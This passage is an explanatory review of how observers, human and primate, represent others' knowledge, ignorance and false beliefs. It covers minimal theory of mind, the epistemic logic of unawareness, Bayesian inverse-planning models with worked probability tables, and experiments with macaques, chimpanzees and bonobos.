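*Actual Knowledge*, Phillips and colleagues' reply to their commentators, suggests that an observer who attributes knowledge needs only one representation of the world, keeping track of which parts of it others also know, and that only belief requires a separate representation. This fits awkwardly with Phillips and Norby's insistence on two maps, although one map with some parts marked as known to the partner could serve much the same purpose.

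*Actual Knowledge* also distinguishes ignorance from awareness of one's own ignorance. An observer who thinks only that the partner doesn't know where the grape is can base predictions on the other things the partner knows. To predict that the partner will look for an answer, the observer must also think that the partner realises they don't know. The reply mentions a suggestion that this requires a mental symbol for "not", so that the observer can represent the partner as knowing that they do *not* know.

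### Tracking a false belief without the concept of belief

Awareness relations explain how an observer could manage without attributing false beliefs. In *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, Butterfill and Apperly (2013) ask how an observer who lacks the concept of belief could predict what someone with a false belief will do. They compare this to avoiding toxic food by its smell. Someone who doesn't know what a toxin is can still avoid most spoiled food, because bad smells usually go with toxicity. They ask whether belief similarly goes with something an observer could detect without understanding belief.

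They build up the observer's abilities through four principles, each of which an observer could have without the ones after it:

- Bodily movements form units directed at goals. A goal is just the outcome that the movements serve to bring about, so the observer need not think of it as anything in the agent's mind.
- Agents can act on a particular object only if they have encountered it. They encounter it when it is near enough and well enough lit, with no barrier in the way.
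- Agents *register* an object at the place where they last encountered it, and can act on it successfully only if it is still there.
- Agents who act on an object act as if it were in the place where they register it.

The partner who missed the swap last encountered the grape in box B. An observer with only the first three principles can predict that this partner will fail to get the grape, but not where the partner will look. With the fourth, the observer can predict that the partner will open B.

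Registration relates a person, an object and a place. Leslie's account of belief also has three parts, but one of them is a proposition, which the observer must keep separate from their own view of the world. Registration doesn't involve a proposition, so it might demand less of an infant or a jay. But it can't capture every false belief. A man who jumps into a doorway because he wrongly thinks it is raining has not encountered any rain, so he cannot register it anywhere.

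The partner who saw nothing is difficult for a similar reason. By the second principle, this partner cannot act on the grape, so the observer cannot make sense of someone who opens a box hoping to find it. Butterfill and Apperly suggest that the scheme could be extended to kinds of food and to properties other than location, but a partner who is guessing where the food is would still have no location at which to register it.

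Butterfill and Apperly do not claim that any particular animal or infant uses these principles. They also accept that on some definitions using them would not count as theory of mind, because the observer never represents a representation. It counts in the narrow sense used here, because the observer models what the partner gets wrong as a result of what the partner didn't see.

These accounts make different predictions in one case. The partner sees the grape go into box A. While the partner is looking away, someone takes the grape out and puts it straight back. An observer who attributes beliefs or registrations should still expect the partner to open A. An observer who forms awareness relations should have no expectation about where the partner will search, because the relation ended when the grape moved without the partner's awareness. Horschler and colleagues derived this odd prediction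 from the awareness relations hypothesis, and their experiment with rhesus macaques supported it.

*Actual Knowledge* presents the same result as evidence that monkeys attribute knowledge. On this interpretation, the partner's belief is now true only by luck, so the partner no longer knows where the grape is. But this case is much less clear than that of John and his keys. If a man leaves his keys on the hall table, and his wife picks them up and puts them back, most people would probably say that he still knows where they are. Awareness relations explain the result whether or not the partner still knows where the grape is.

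### Whether not knowing is a mental state

Jacob's main objection is that there may be no mental state for the observer to attribute. He lists three ways in which someone can fail to know that there is a banana in a box. She may believe that there is one when the box is empty. She may believe that there is one and be right only by luck. Or there may be one that she does not represent. The first two are beliefs, and beliefs are not factive states. The third is the absence of a representation, which is hard to describe as a state of mind.

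Nanay (2020), in *Vicarious representation*, raises a similar doubt. He imagines looking out of a window at his neighbour, who has not noticed a tiger coming up behind her. He reacts at once, but asks what mental state he could be attributing to her, since she has no thoughts about tigers. He could be attributing unawareness of the tiger to her and comparing it with his own awareness, but he finds this too complicated for such an instinctive reaction. He proposes instead that he represents the tiger as something for *her* to run away from, which describes the tiger and not her mind.

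That may explain his alarm, but not what he would shout. He could be just as alarmed if she had seen the tiger and frozen. Shouting "Behind you!" is useful mainly if she hasn't seen it, so his choice of what to shout depends on what she has missed.

A defender of factive theory of mind can accept that not knowing isn't a mental state. A driver who notices that the fuel tank is empty has learned something about the tank, even though emptiness is not a kind of fuel. Likewise, an observer can attribute to the partner the states the partner has, such as wanting a grape and having seen two shut boxes, and add that nothing the partner has learned shows which box the grape is in. This fact about the partner's mind changes what the observer should predict. Jacob himself accepts that failure to know may be a "mental fact" worth tracking, even if it is not a mental state.

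His objection does expose a weakness in the comparison with maps. If the observer removes "the grape is in A" from the partner's map, nothing on that map represents the partner's ignorance. To represent it, the observer also has to think of the map as the *partner's* and treat it as complete about where the grape is. Phillips and Norby do say that the observer attributes the map to the other agent, but the comparison doesn't show what that involves. Deleting the statement alone achieves no more than an awareness relation would.

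Jacob also points out that desires are not factive, since people want things that have not happened, so factive attributions alone cannot predict what anyone will do. But the observer can use theory of agency to attribute desires.

An observer has to recognise something as a being that could know before thinking of it as ignorant. A stone has no information about where the grape is, but nobody thinks of it as failing to know, because it cannot take in information and has no choices for information to change. The partner wants something, can see and hear, and would choose differently after a look under the lid. Nanay draws a similar line. He argues that seeing a tiger about to attack a cardboard box would not trigger the same reaction as seeing it approach his neighbour, because a box cannot act.

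### The logic of not knowing

Logicians write K*p* for "the agent knows that *p*" and use ¬ for "not". Let *p* be "the grape is in box A". Then the partner is ignorant of whether *p* if they know neither that it is true nor that it is false:

¬K*p* and ¬K¬*p*

The usual formula for being unaware of *p* looks similar:

¬K*p* and ¬K¬K*p*

Here the partner doesn't know that the grape is in A, and doesn't know that they don't know. If they realised that they didn't know, K¬K*p* would be true, and they might ask someone.

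The formulas for ignorance and unawareness apply to more cases than the ordinary words do. The partner who missed the swap believes that the grape is in B. This is false, so the partner doesn't know it, and they don't know that it is false either, so the formula for ignorance applies. The partner also thinks that they know it, and so doesn't know that they don't. The formula for unawareness therefore applies too, even though the partner may have been thinking about the grape. The logic needs a second symbol, for belief, to distinguish false belief from ignorance and unawareness. A stone also satisfies both formulas, because it knows nothing, so the logic has to assume that K applies only to beings that can know.

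In the standard models of knowledge, a *state* is one complete way the world might be, and an agent knows whatever is true in every state it cannot rule out. For the partner who saw nothing, there are two such states, one with the grape in A and one with the grape in B. Since *p* is true in only one of them, the partner doesn't know *p*. These models also assume that the partner would be unable to rule out either state, whichever was real. So "the partner does not know *p*" is true in both states, and the partner therefore knows that they don't know *p*.

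The same reasoning works for any statement. In these models, whenever an agent doesn't know something, the agent knows that they don't know it (¬K*p* implies K¬K*p*). The formula for unawareness requires ¬K*p* without K¬K*p*, so no agent in these models can be unaware of anything, and the models can't represent the visitor who has never wondered what is in the boxes.

An obvious remedy is to let what the agent can rule out depend on which state is real. Suppose a bell rings whenever someone swaps the food. If it rings, the partner knows there has been a swap. If it stays silent, the partner doesn't think about swaps at all, and so rules nothing out. In the silent state, the partner doesn't know there has been a swap, since there hasn't been one. They also don't know that they don't know, because they haven't ruled out the state in which the bell rings and they do know. With this change, the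 partner satisfies the formula for unawareness.

Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini showed in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (1998) that this remedy doesn't work for long. They set three requirements that any notion of unawareness should meet:

- Someone who is unaware of a thing does not know it, and does not know that they don't know it.
- Nobody knows that they are unaware of a particular thing.
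- Someone who is unaware of a thing is also unaware of being unaware of it.

They then proved that, under the three requirements, agents who know everything that is true in all states cannot be unaware of anything. If agents need not know all such truths but do know whatever follows from what they know, then an agent who is unaware of even one thing knows nothing.

For the proof, suppose that the partner is unaware of swaps. Then the partner is also unaware of being unaware of them, and so does not know "I do not know that I am unaware of swaps". That statement is true in every state, because nobody ever knows that they are unaware of a particular thing. An agent who knows everything that is true in every state must therefore know it. So must an agent who knows even one thing and knows what follows from it, because a statement that is true in every state follows from any other statement.

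The partner in the bell example violates the third requirement. The statement "I do not know that I am unaware of swaps" is true whether or not the bell rings, so the partner knows it. But a partner who has never thought about swaps could not have that thought.

To represent unawareness, an observer must track which questions the target has in mind as well as which answers the target knows. Removing "the grape is in A" from a map gives the same result for a partner who is wondering where the grape is and a visitor who thinks the boxes are furniture. Phillips and Norby say that someone looking for bananas who doesn't know there is one in a box won't immediately look there. That is a reasonable prediction about someone who has not thought of the box, but a partner who knows that one of two boxes holds a grape will probably open one, with an even chance of being right.

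## Computing goals and beliefs from actions and access

An observer who knows what a partner saw must still judge how much the partner's choice reveals. If the partner opened B after watching someone fill the boxes, the partner probably likes carrots, but the observer may want to know how probable that is. The observer may also be unsure what the partner saw. Psychologists have calculated answers to both problems and compared them with people's judgements.

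### Planning in reverse

Someone who plans starts from a goal and works out what to do. An observer starts from what someone did and works back to the goal, which Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compare with the way vision works back from an image to the scene that produced it. They express this *inverse planning* with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

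P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The vertical bar means "given". The last term is the *prior*, which is how likely the goal was before the agent did anything. The term before it is the *likelihood*, or how probable these actions would be for an agent with that goal. The observer multiplies the two for every possible goal, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the probabilities add up to 1.

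The observer finds the likelihood by working out how someone with each goal would plan. In the mazes that Baker and colleagues used, every step carries a penalty of 1, or √2 if it is diagonal, until the agent reaches its goal. The best plan is therefore the shortest route. Real agents don't always follow the best plan, so the model makes better actions more likely but not certain. The agent nearly always takes the best step when a number called β is high, and wanders more often as β falls.

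This formula expresses the principle of rational action mathematically. It includes the environment but not the agent's view of it. Baker and colleagues describe this as the special case in which the agent can see everything, so its beliefs match the world.

In the first experiment, sixteen people watched animated "aliens" move through mazes with three marked goals. The film paused partway along each path, and people rated how likely the alien was to be heading for each goal. Some mazes had a solid wall in the way, and others had a wall with a gap. When an alien went around a wall with a gap, people thought it less likely to be heading for the goal that the gap led to. They did not infer this when it took the same path around a solid wall, because there was no shortcut it could have taken.

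The most accurate version of the model allowed aliens to change their goals. Its predictions correlated with people's average ratings at 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect match, against 0.82 for a version in which each alien had one fixed goal. But a simpler rule, that an alien wants whatever it last moved towards, reached 0.96. The evidence for inverse planning over this rule comes from a small set of paths where the rule failed, mainly those whose latest steps led equally towards two goals. On these paths, people still rated one goal nearly twice as likely if the earlier part of the path suited it better, whereas the rule predicted about equal ratings.

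Because the model ignores beliefs, even the version with changing goals has only two ways to explain why someone who likes grapes would choose B after not seeing the swap: a slip or a change of taste.

### The two boxes in numbers

To account for the partner's ignorance, the observer has to calculate the likelihood from what the partner *thinks* is in the boxes. Suppose the grape is in box A and the carrot is in box B, and the observer doesn't know which food the partner prefers, so each has a prior of 0.5. The partner has a 90% chance of opening the box they think holds the food they want, and a 10% chance of opening the other. A partner who has no idea where the food is has a 50% chance of opening either box.

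Take the partner who saw the food go into the boxes, and who then opens B:

- If they want the carrot, they open B with probability 0.9. Multiplying by the prior gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.
- If they want the grape, they open B only by a slip, with probability 0.1. This gives 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.
- The total is 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50, so the probability that they want the carrot is 0.45 ÷ 0.50 = 0.9.

The same steps work for the other partners:

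| What the partner saw | Wants the carrot and opens B | Wants the grape and opens B | Probability of wanting the carrot, given B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grape go into A and the carrot into B | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.45 ÷ 0.50 = 0.9 |
| Nothing | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.25 ÷ 0.50 = 0.5 |
| The grape in B and the carrot in A, but not the swap | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.05 ÷ 0.50 = 0.1 |

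An observer with only a theory of agency always uses the top row. This observer will be 90% sure that the partner who missed the swap likes carrots, when the evidence supports only 10% confidence.

The observer may not know what the partner saw. Suppose it is a coin toss whether the partner saw the food go in or saw nothing. The observer then averages the likelihoods over the two possibilities:

- If the partner wants the carrot, the probability of opening B is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7.
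- If the partner wants the grape, it is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3.
- Multiplying each by the prior of 0.5 gives 0.35 and 0.15, so the probability that the partner wants the carrot is 0.35 ÷ 0.50 = 0.7.

The observer can also reverse the calculation and use a known preference to infer what the partner saw. Suppose the observer is already 90% sure that the partner prefers grapes, and thinks all three rows of the table are equally likely. The partner then opens B. The probability of this choice was 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 if the partner saw the food go in, 0.5 if they saw nothing, and 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 if they missed the swap. Dividing each by the total of 1.5 gives the updated probabilities of the three rows, about 0.12, 0.33 and 0.55, so an unexpected choice by someone whose preference is well known is evidence that they missed something.

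### When the agent sees only part of the world

In the two-box example, the partner's information is fixed before the partner acts, but someone walking around a town gains information on the way and may walk somewhere just to look. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) modelled how people attribute beliefs and desires together. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) tested a model that also covers what the agent sees. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) describes this Bayesian approach as the mainstream way to handle uncertainty in the field.

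For a single action, the 2017 model multiplies four terms:

P(beliefs, desires, percepts, situation | action) ∝
P(action | new belief, desires) × P(new belief | percept, old belief) × P(percept | situation) × P(old belief, desires, situation)

The formula, read from right to left, follows the order of events. The agent starts in a situation with a belief and some desires. It sees whatever is in its line of sight, revises its belief, and takes a step that makes sense given the new belief and its desires. A belief here assigns a probability to each possible state of the world, and the observer considers many possible beliefs. For a longer path, the observer repeats the calculation at each step.

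In the study's main example, a student leaves his office to find lunch. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) sometimes come to campus, but there are only two spots where they can park. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, turns back and eats at the Korean truck.

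People who watched this judged that he liked Mexican food best and Lebanese least, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck. No Mexican truck appears in the scene, so a rule that selects goals only from the objects present can't give this answer. The model reaches it by elimination. The student would have stopped at the first truck if he had liked Korean food best, and stayed at the second if he had liked Lebanese food best. He probably wouldn't have walked around the building unless he thought there was a fair chance of finding something better there. If the far spot had been empty, observers could not have told whether he was hoping for the Mexican truck or the Lebanese one, and both people's ratings and the model's predictions reflected this uncertainty.

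In the first experiment, sixteen people rated the student's desires and his initial beliefs in 73 such scenarios. In the second, 176 people saw only an agent's path and had to work out where three food carts stood. They knew that the agent preferred the Afghani cart to the Burmese one and both to the Colombian one, and that the Afghani and Burmese carts might each be closed. In one scenario the agent looked at the north spot, went to the west spot, then returned to the north one and ate there. People concluded that the Burmese cart was in the north and the Afghani cart in the west. The Afghani cart must have been closed, or the agent would have eaten there.

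This is a case of egocentric ignorance, which Phillips and Norby handled with a set of 24 maps, one for each combination of cart positions and closures. The model then identifies which maps would make the agent's path sensible.

Baker and colleagues compared the full model with two versions that each lacked a part, and with a rule that predicts ratings directly from movements. The table gives each one's correlation with people's average judgements.

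| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Cart positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent knows the whole scene | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement rule | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The version in which the agent knows the whole scene is a theory of agency in the sense used here. As expected, it could not predict people's belief ratings at all, but it also did worse at predicting their desire ratings. So an observer who ignores what the agent doesn't know may also misjudge what the agent wants. The version in which walking takes no effort failed partly because a detour must take effort to show how much the student hopes to find.

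The movement rule predicted belief ratings as well as the full model did, so those ratings alone are poor evidence that people reason about planning. However, the rule's predictions fell into two clusters, while people's ratings were more spread out. The rule also needed 10 weights fitted to people's answers in the first experiment and 48 in the second. Better evidence for the full model is that it predicted all three kinds of judgement with the same account of seeing, believing and planning.

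The results for desires are less impressive than they look, because the 73 scenarios fall into seven types and people's desire ratings hardly varied within a type. After controlling for type, the model's predictions for individual scenarios were almost uncorrelated with those ratings (r = 0.07). Belief ratings did vary within types, and the model predicted some of that variation.

The display in the first experiment also showed people what the agent could see at each step, so they had to reason from this information but not work it out for themselves. The participants were adults, so the study doesn't show when children can reason this way. Baker and colleagues don't claim that people consider every pairing of belief and desire at once. They suggest that people might settle on a likely desire and then use it to judge the belief.

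The model can explain why an ignorant agent looks for information. If the building had a window closer than the corner, an agent who was unsure about the far spot would sometimes look through it first. The agent has no separate goal of finding out, but looking can still be worthwhile because it helps the agent choose where to eat. The same reasoning would lead a partner who saw nothing to peek into the boxes, if peeking took little effort and the rules allowed it. But like the standard models of knowledge, this one can't represent the visitor who took the boxes for furniture, because its agents always assign some probability to each possible state of the world.

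### From what reached someone to what they believe

The student learns about the trucks only by looking. People also learn from what others tell them, and they trust some sources more than others. In *The Theory of Mind Utility*, Gurney and Marsella (2026) describe how an observer could infer what a person believes from what that person has seen and what each source has told them. Their theory specifies what information the observer uses and what kind of answer results, but not how a brain or a program would compute that answer.

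The observer first reconstructs the target's access history, including the order of events, because that order can determine what the target believes. The observer then builds a small graph for the occasion. Its points are agents and possible facts, including some that aren't true, such as "the grape is in B". Arrows run from agents to facts or to other agents. Each arrow has a type, such as belief, desire or trust, and a strength between 0 and 1. It also has a number for how well the observer can detect the relationship, and another for how reliable the relationship has been in the observer's earlier attempts to explain someone.

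The graph separates false beliefs from absent ones, which Gurney and Marsella think informal accounts tend to confuse. A target has a *false belief* if a belief arrow leads to something untrue, as when the partner who missed the swap has an arrow to "the grape is in B". A belief is *absent* if there is no arrow because the information never reached the target. The partner who saw nothing, for example, has no arrow to either location.

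The visitor who thought the boxes were furniture has no such arrow either, so a missing arrow doesn't distinguish ignorance from unawareness. The observer could show the difference by giving the partner who is wondering an arrow to "one of these boxes holds a grape", but the definition of absent belief doesn't require this arrow.

Gurney and Marsella argue that Bayesian models generally take beliefs as given. The food-truck model does this with the student's initial belief, since it considers a range of possibilities without explaining where they came from. But it does update the belief from what the student sees. The larger gap is that it doesn't represent testimony or differences in how trustworthy sources are.

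To choose between graphs, the observer generates a candidate that fits the target's history, scores from 0 to 1 how well it explains what the target did, and tries another if necessary. Gurney and Marsella call this *generate-and-filter*. In their example program, confidence after *n* candidates with scores *f*₁ to *f*ₙ is

C = 1 − (1 − *f*₁) × (1 − *f*₂) × … × (1 − *f*ₙ)

If C rises above 0.9, the observer stops and accepts the candidate with the best score. If the attempts run out first, the observer tentatively accepts the best candidate when C is at least 0.5 and rejects it otherwise.

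This measure behaves differently from a probability. Suppose the partner saw nothing and opened B, and the observer scores each explanation by how probable it makes the choice. "Wants the carrot and guessed" and "wants the grape and guessed" each score 0.5, so confidence is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. That is enough to accept one of them tentatively, although they are tied. Under Bayes' rule each would stay at 0.5. Gurney and Marsella acknowledge that high confidence means only that the behaviour makes sense, and that other explanations may also fit.

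Their worked example is a bag of popcorn with a label that reads "chocolate". Sam can't see inside, and an observer has to say what she believes is in it:

- *Sam has only read the label.* Her history supports chocolate, so the observer attributes a false belief.
- *A trusted friend first told Sam that the bag holds popcorn and that she should ignore the label.* The friend's word outweighs the label, so Sam believes it holds popcorn. Some language models have got a version of this case wrong.
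- *Sam has never come across the bag.* She has no belief about its contents, true or false.
- *The observer is convinced that Sam thinks the bag holds pickles.* Every candidate built on this idea scores badly, and the observer rejects them all. The failure lowers the credibility of the pickle arrow, which makes the observer more open to popcorn next time. Later evidence can restore some of that credibility, but never all of it.

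In each version the observer also sees how Sam behaves, and when Sam believes the friend, she already treats the bag as if it holds popcorn. So the example doesn't cleanly show that an access history would be enough by itself. The simulation shows more clearly what the history contributes. In the version with the friend, the program attributed to Sam the belief that the bag held popcorn if it represented either her trust in the friend or the instruction to ignore the label. If it represented neither, it attributed the belief that the bag held chocolate.

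Gurney and Marsella collected no data from people. They present the simulation as a check that their definitions are consistent and can be implemented in a program. They chose its scoring rules and thresholds for illustration. The scoring in the popcorn test ignores the order of events, so it doesn't test their claim that order matters.

It would count against the theory if changing the order or source of information left people's attributions the same where the theory predicts a difference. So would evidence that people have to keep several explanations in mind, with a probability for each, instead of settling on one. The average ratings from the food-truck study can't show which people do, because an average over sixteen people can be finely graded even if each person chose a single explanation. It would also count against the theory if a failed attempt to understand someone had no effect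 on later attempts.

### One action, many explanations

All of these methods face the same difficulty, which is that many pairs of goal and belief lead to the same action. Suppose the partner either saw the food go into the boxes or missed the swap, each with probability 0.5, and the observer again has no idea which food they prefer. After the partner opens B, the four combinations have these probabilities:

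| | Saw the food go in | Missed the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the carrot | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Wants the grape | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Each row (the partner's taste) and each column (what the partner saw) adds up to 0.5, so the observer knows no more about either than before. But the observer has learned how the two are related. If the observer later learns that the partner missed the swap, they can be 90% sure that the partner wanted the grape. This is why Baker and colleagues have their model infer beliefs and desires jointly.

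Repeating the same test doesn't help if the partner either always sees where the food really is or always misses a swap. A partner who opens B ten times in a row may prefer carrots and know they are in B, or prefer grapes and wrongly believe they are in B. The ten choices fit both explanations equally well.

The observer can make progress by changing what the partner sees. Suppose that next time the observer makes sure the partner watches the grape go into A and the carrot into B, and the partner opens A. Someone who wants the grape does this with probability 0.9, and someone who wants the carrot with probability 0.1. If the partner's taste hasn't changed, the observer can multiply the bottom row of the table by 0.9 and the top row by 0.1, then divide by the new total of 0.5:

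| | Saw the food go in the first time | Missed the swap the first time |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the carrot | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Wants the grape | 0.09 | 0.81 |

The probability that the partner wants the grape is now 0.9. The probability that they missed the swap the first time has risen from 0.5 to 0.82, although the new evidence is about a different occasion.

Watching for longer can also help if later events distinguish between the explanations. When the student walks around the building, he may be hoping for either hidden truck, and we can rule out a preference for Lebanese food only when he returns to the Korean truck. A partner's expression when they find the carrot may also be informative. Wu, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions*, varied whether agents wanted, expected and caused an outcome, and found that people could infer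 what the agents wanted from their emotional reactions.

Baker and colleagues point out that infinitely many goals fit any behaviour, even that of an agent who sees everything, because an observer can explain any turn by adding another stop. A Bayesian model limits this by giving complicated goals a lower prior probability, so they need more evidence. In their third experiment, 23 people saw aliens take one or more routes to a goal and predicted the route from a new starting point. One small detour could be accidental, but several routes from different starting points that all bent through the same place suggested that the alien meant to go there. People's predictions correlated closely with those of a model that allowed for such stops (r = 0.96), but not with those of a model that assumed a single fixed goal (r = −0.03).

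The observer also needs to know how consistently the agent acts on its goals and beliefs. The calculations for the two boxes assumed 90% consistency, but if a partner opens boxes at random, their choices show nothing about what they like or know. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* that models of this kind can't fully recover people's mental states because they don't properly account for limits on people's information, thinking and time. For example, a partner in a hurry may open the nearer box despite knowing that the grape is in the other one.

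## What apes and monkeys understand about missing information

The adults who watched a student look for lunch used what he could see to work out what he wanted. The same skill would help a chimpanzee reach food before a stronger animal takes it. Many experiments, however, have required primates to cooperate with people to get food. *Japanese Macaques’ (Macaca fuscata) sensitivity to human gaze and visual perspective* reports the common criticism of this approach that primates usually compete for food with members of their own species. Some of the best-known evidence therefore comes from contests over food.

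### Competing with a rival who has missed something

In 2000, Brian Hare and colleagues had a subordinate chimpanzee compete with a dominant one. Both could see one piece of food, but only the subordinate could see another. As Nanay reports, the subordinate strongly preferred the piece that the dominant couldn't see. Some researchers disputed the result, but it held up in a later experiment with better controls. In 2001, Hare and colleagues found that subordinates were also more willing to go for hidden food if the dominant had not seen anyone hide it.

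The 2001 study also included uninformed rivals, like the partner who saw nothing, and misinformed rivals, like the partner who missed the swap. According to Horschler and colleagues, subordinates treated both kinds of rival the same way. But the subordinates may have had little reason to treat them differently, since neither was likely to go straight to the food.

These chimpanzees were sensitive to what a rival had seen, so they were not assuming that it knew whatever they knew. But they could have succeeded without representing the rival as ignorant. The subordinate could use awareness relations, mentally linking the dominant only to food the dominant has seen. It would then expect no competition for the hidden piece and go ahead. Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, accept that earlier controlled studies generally have this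 weakness. In those studies, researchers can make a definite prediction about an animal that attributes knowledge, but not about one that attributes ignorance.

A 2008 experiment by Juliane Kaminski and colleagues, which Horschler and colleagues describe, produced a stranger result. Two chimpanzees watched an experimenter hide good food in one of three buckets. While one of them, the rival, couldn't see, the experimenter either moved the food to a different bucket or just lifted it and put it back. The rival then chose a bucket while the other chimpanzee couldn't see. The other chimpanzee could then try a bucket or take less attractive food that it was sure to get.

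A rival that had not seen the good food moved to another bucket should have chosen the old bucket, leaving the food where it was. A rival that had missed only the food being lifted and put back should have chosen the right bucket, so the food was probably gone. The chimpanzees should therefore have gambled on the good food in the first case and played safe in the second, but they gambled in both cases more often than in two control conditions. This mistake would be expected if chimpanzees stop linking a rival to food once someone handles it out of the rival's sight, but not if they track what the rival knows or believes.

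Horschler and colleagues also cite studies of deception suggesting that primates avoid letting others find things out but do not actively make others ignorant. This evidence is weaker support for awareness relations, because an animal that formed such relations would also gain from breaking one.

### Monkeys and the fruit that moved

In *Monkeys represent others' knowledge but not their beliefs*, Marticorena, Ruiz and colleagues (2011) gave rhesus macaques a looking-time test that researchers had recently used with 15-month-old infants. The monkeys saw an experimenter watch a lemon roll into one of two boxes. They looked longer if the experimenter then searched the wrong box, so they apparently expected the experimenter to search the right one.

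Yale Scientific describes another task in which the lemon rolled into box A. A screen then rose in front of the experimenter's face, and the lemon rolled to box B. This time the monkeys looked for equally long whichever box the experimenter searched.

The monkeys had no expectation about which box the experimenter would search. They would have expected a search of box B if they had assumed that the experimenter knew what they knew, and of box A if they had attributed a false belief. Marticorena and colleagues concluded that monkeys represent others' knowledge and ignorance but not their beliefs. However, the result fits awareness relations just as well, because a monkey that had stored nothing about the experimenter's knowledge would also have no expectation.

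To tell these explanations apart, Horschler and colleagues needed a case in which the experimenter still knew where the fruit was but the link should have broken. They tested 144 free-ranging macaques at the Cayo Santiago Field Station. Each monkey saw an experimenter watch a plastic lemon slide along a track into one of two boxes, then raise a screen that blocked his own view. In one condition, the lemon slid out of the box and straight back in. In the other, the box flipped open and shut, showing the lemon still inside. The experimenter lowered the screen, reached into one of the boxes and held still for ten seconds while a camera recorded the monkey's face.

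A second experiment with 199 monkeys used an apple and reversed the directions in which the fruit and the box moved. In the first experiment, the lemon had moved towards the middle of the stage, where the experimenter sat, and might have drawn attention to the fact that he couldn't see. The table gives the average looking times in seconds.

| Experiment and unseen event | He reached into the wrong box | He reached into the right box |
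|---|---|---|
| First: the lemon left its box and returned | 3.54 | 3.64 |
| First: the box opened and closed | 3.19 | 2.32 |
| Second: the apple left its box and returned | 3.63 | 3.62 |
| Second: the box opened and closed | 3.65 | 2.36 |

After the box moved, monkeys looked longer at a wrong reach than at a correct one. After the fruit moved, they looked equally long at both, although the experimenter's information was just as good. The awareness relations account predicts this difference, because only the fruit's movement should break the experimenter's link to the fruit.

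The evidence for a difference between the two conditions is weaker than the table suggests. A direct test of whether the fruit's movement changed the monkeys' response to a wrong reach found no reliable difference in the first experiment (p = 0.32) and only a modestly reliable one in the second (p = 0.04). Monkeys that had seen the fruit move looked at both reaches about as long as other monkeys looked at the wrong reach after the box moved. The moving fruit might have held their interest and hidden a smaller difference in how long they looked at each reach.

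The researchers excluded another 165 monkeys from the first experiment and 178 from the second, mostly because they missed part of the display, wandered off or had taken the test before. The person who decided when to stop a trial didn't know which condition the monkey was in, so these exclusions are unlikely to have produced the pattern.

In a later study, *How do non-human primates represent others' awareness of where objects are hidden?*, Horschler, Santos and MacLean (2021) changed the object itself while the experimenter couldn't see it. The monkeys still expected the experimenter to search correctly when only the object's colour changed, but not when its size and shape changed.

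The experimenter knew where the object was in both cases, so the link does not depend only on whether that knowledge is still accurate. A geometric change seems to break the link more easily than a change of colour. This may be because monkeys treat something with a new size and shape as a new object, which the experimenter has never seen. If so, it would be reasonable for them to have no expectation, and this result would be better evidence of how monkeys identify objects than of how they represent minds.

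Monkeys that look equally long at both outcomes could also have a vague expectation. A monkey that thinks of someone as ignorant might find it plausible for that person to guess either of two boxes, but it should still be surprised if the person does something very unlikely. *Probing Nonhuman Primate Errors on False Belief Tasks* (Royka, Horschler and colleagues, 2024) reports three studies in which people with false beliefs did such unlikely things. The macaques succeeded on a closely matched control, but still seemed to have no expectation about what these people would do. Royka and colleagues conclude that once a scene changes out of someone's view, monkeys keep no representation of what that person was aware of before. These studies are stronger evidence for awareness relations than the two-box results.

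### Bonobos that point for an uninformed partner

An animal that recognises someone's ignorance might also try to correct it. In 2012, Catherine Crockford and colleagues reported that wild chimpanzees gave more warning calls about a snake when nearby groupmates did not know about it. But the callers may have been reacting to the others' behaviour, or calling more because they were more excited.

Townrow and Krupenye tested three male bonobos under more controlled conditions. Nyota was 25, Teco was 13, and Kanzi, well known from earlier research on ape language, was 43. Each bonobo sat across a table from a human partner and watched a second person hide food under one of three cups. In familiarisation trials, the partner also saw where the food was hidden and then turned over the right cup. The bonobo got the food without having to point, and seldom pointed.

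In the test trials, a barrier stood between the partner and the cups while the food was being hidden. The barrier was either opaque or had a window that let the partner watch. Once it was gone, the partner looked over the cups twice, wondered aloud where the food was, and did nothing else for ten seconds, even if the bonobo was already pointing. Townrow told Michigan Public (2025) that the bonobos were sometimes "very frantically trying to get my attention" during these waits.

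Each bonobo had 24 trials with an informed partner and 24 with an uninformed one. The odds of pointing were about 3.4 times as high when the partner was uninformed (95% confidence interval roughly 1.5 to 8.3). For example, a bonobo that pointed on half of the trials with an informed partner would point on about 77% of the trials with an uninformed one. The bonobos also pointed sooner for the uninformed partner (p = 0.005), but the graph of response times counts a trial without pointing as the full ten seconds, so the two measures overlap.

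When the bonobos pointed, they chose the right cup more often than chance in both conditions. Townrow and Krupenye argue that the animals must have kept their own view of the food's location separate from their partner's, which Phillips and Norby require for factive theory of mind. In a control experiment, Nyota pointed more when an ignorant person was present than when nobody was, which suggests that he was communicating rather than just reaching for the food.

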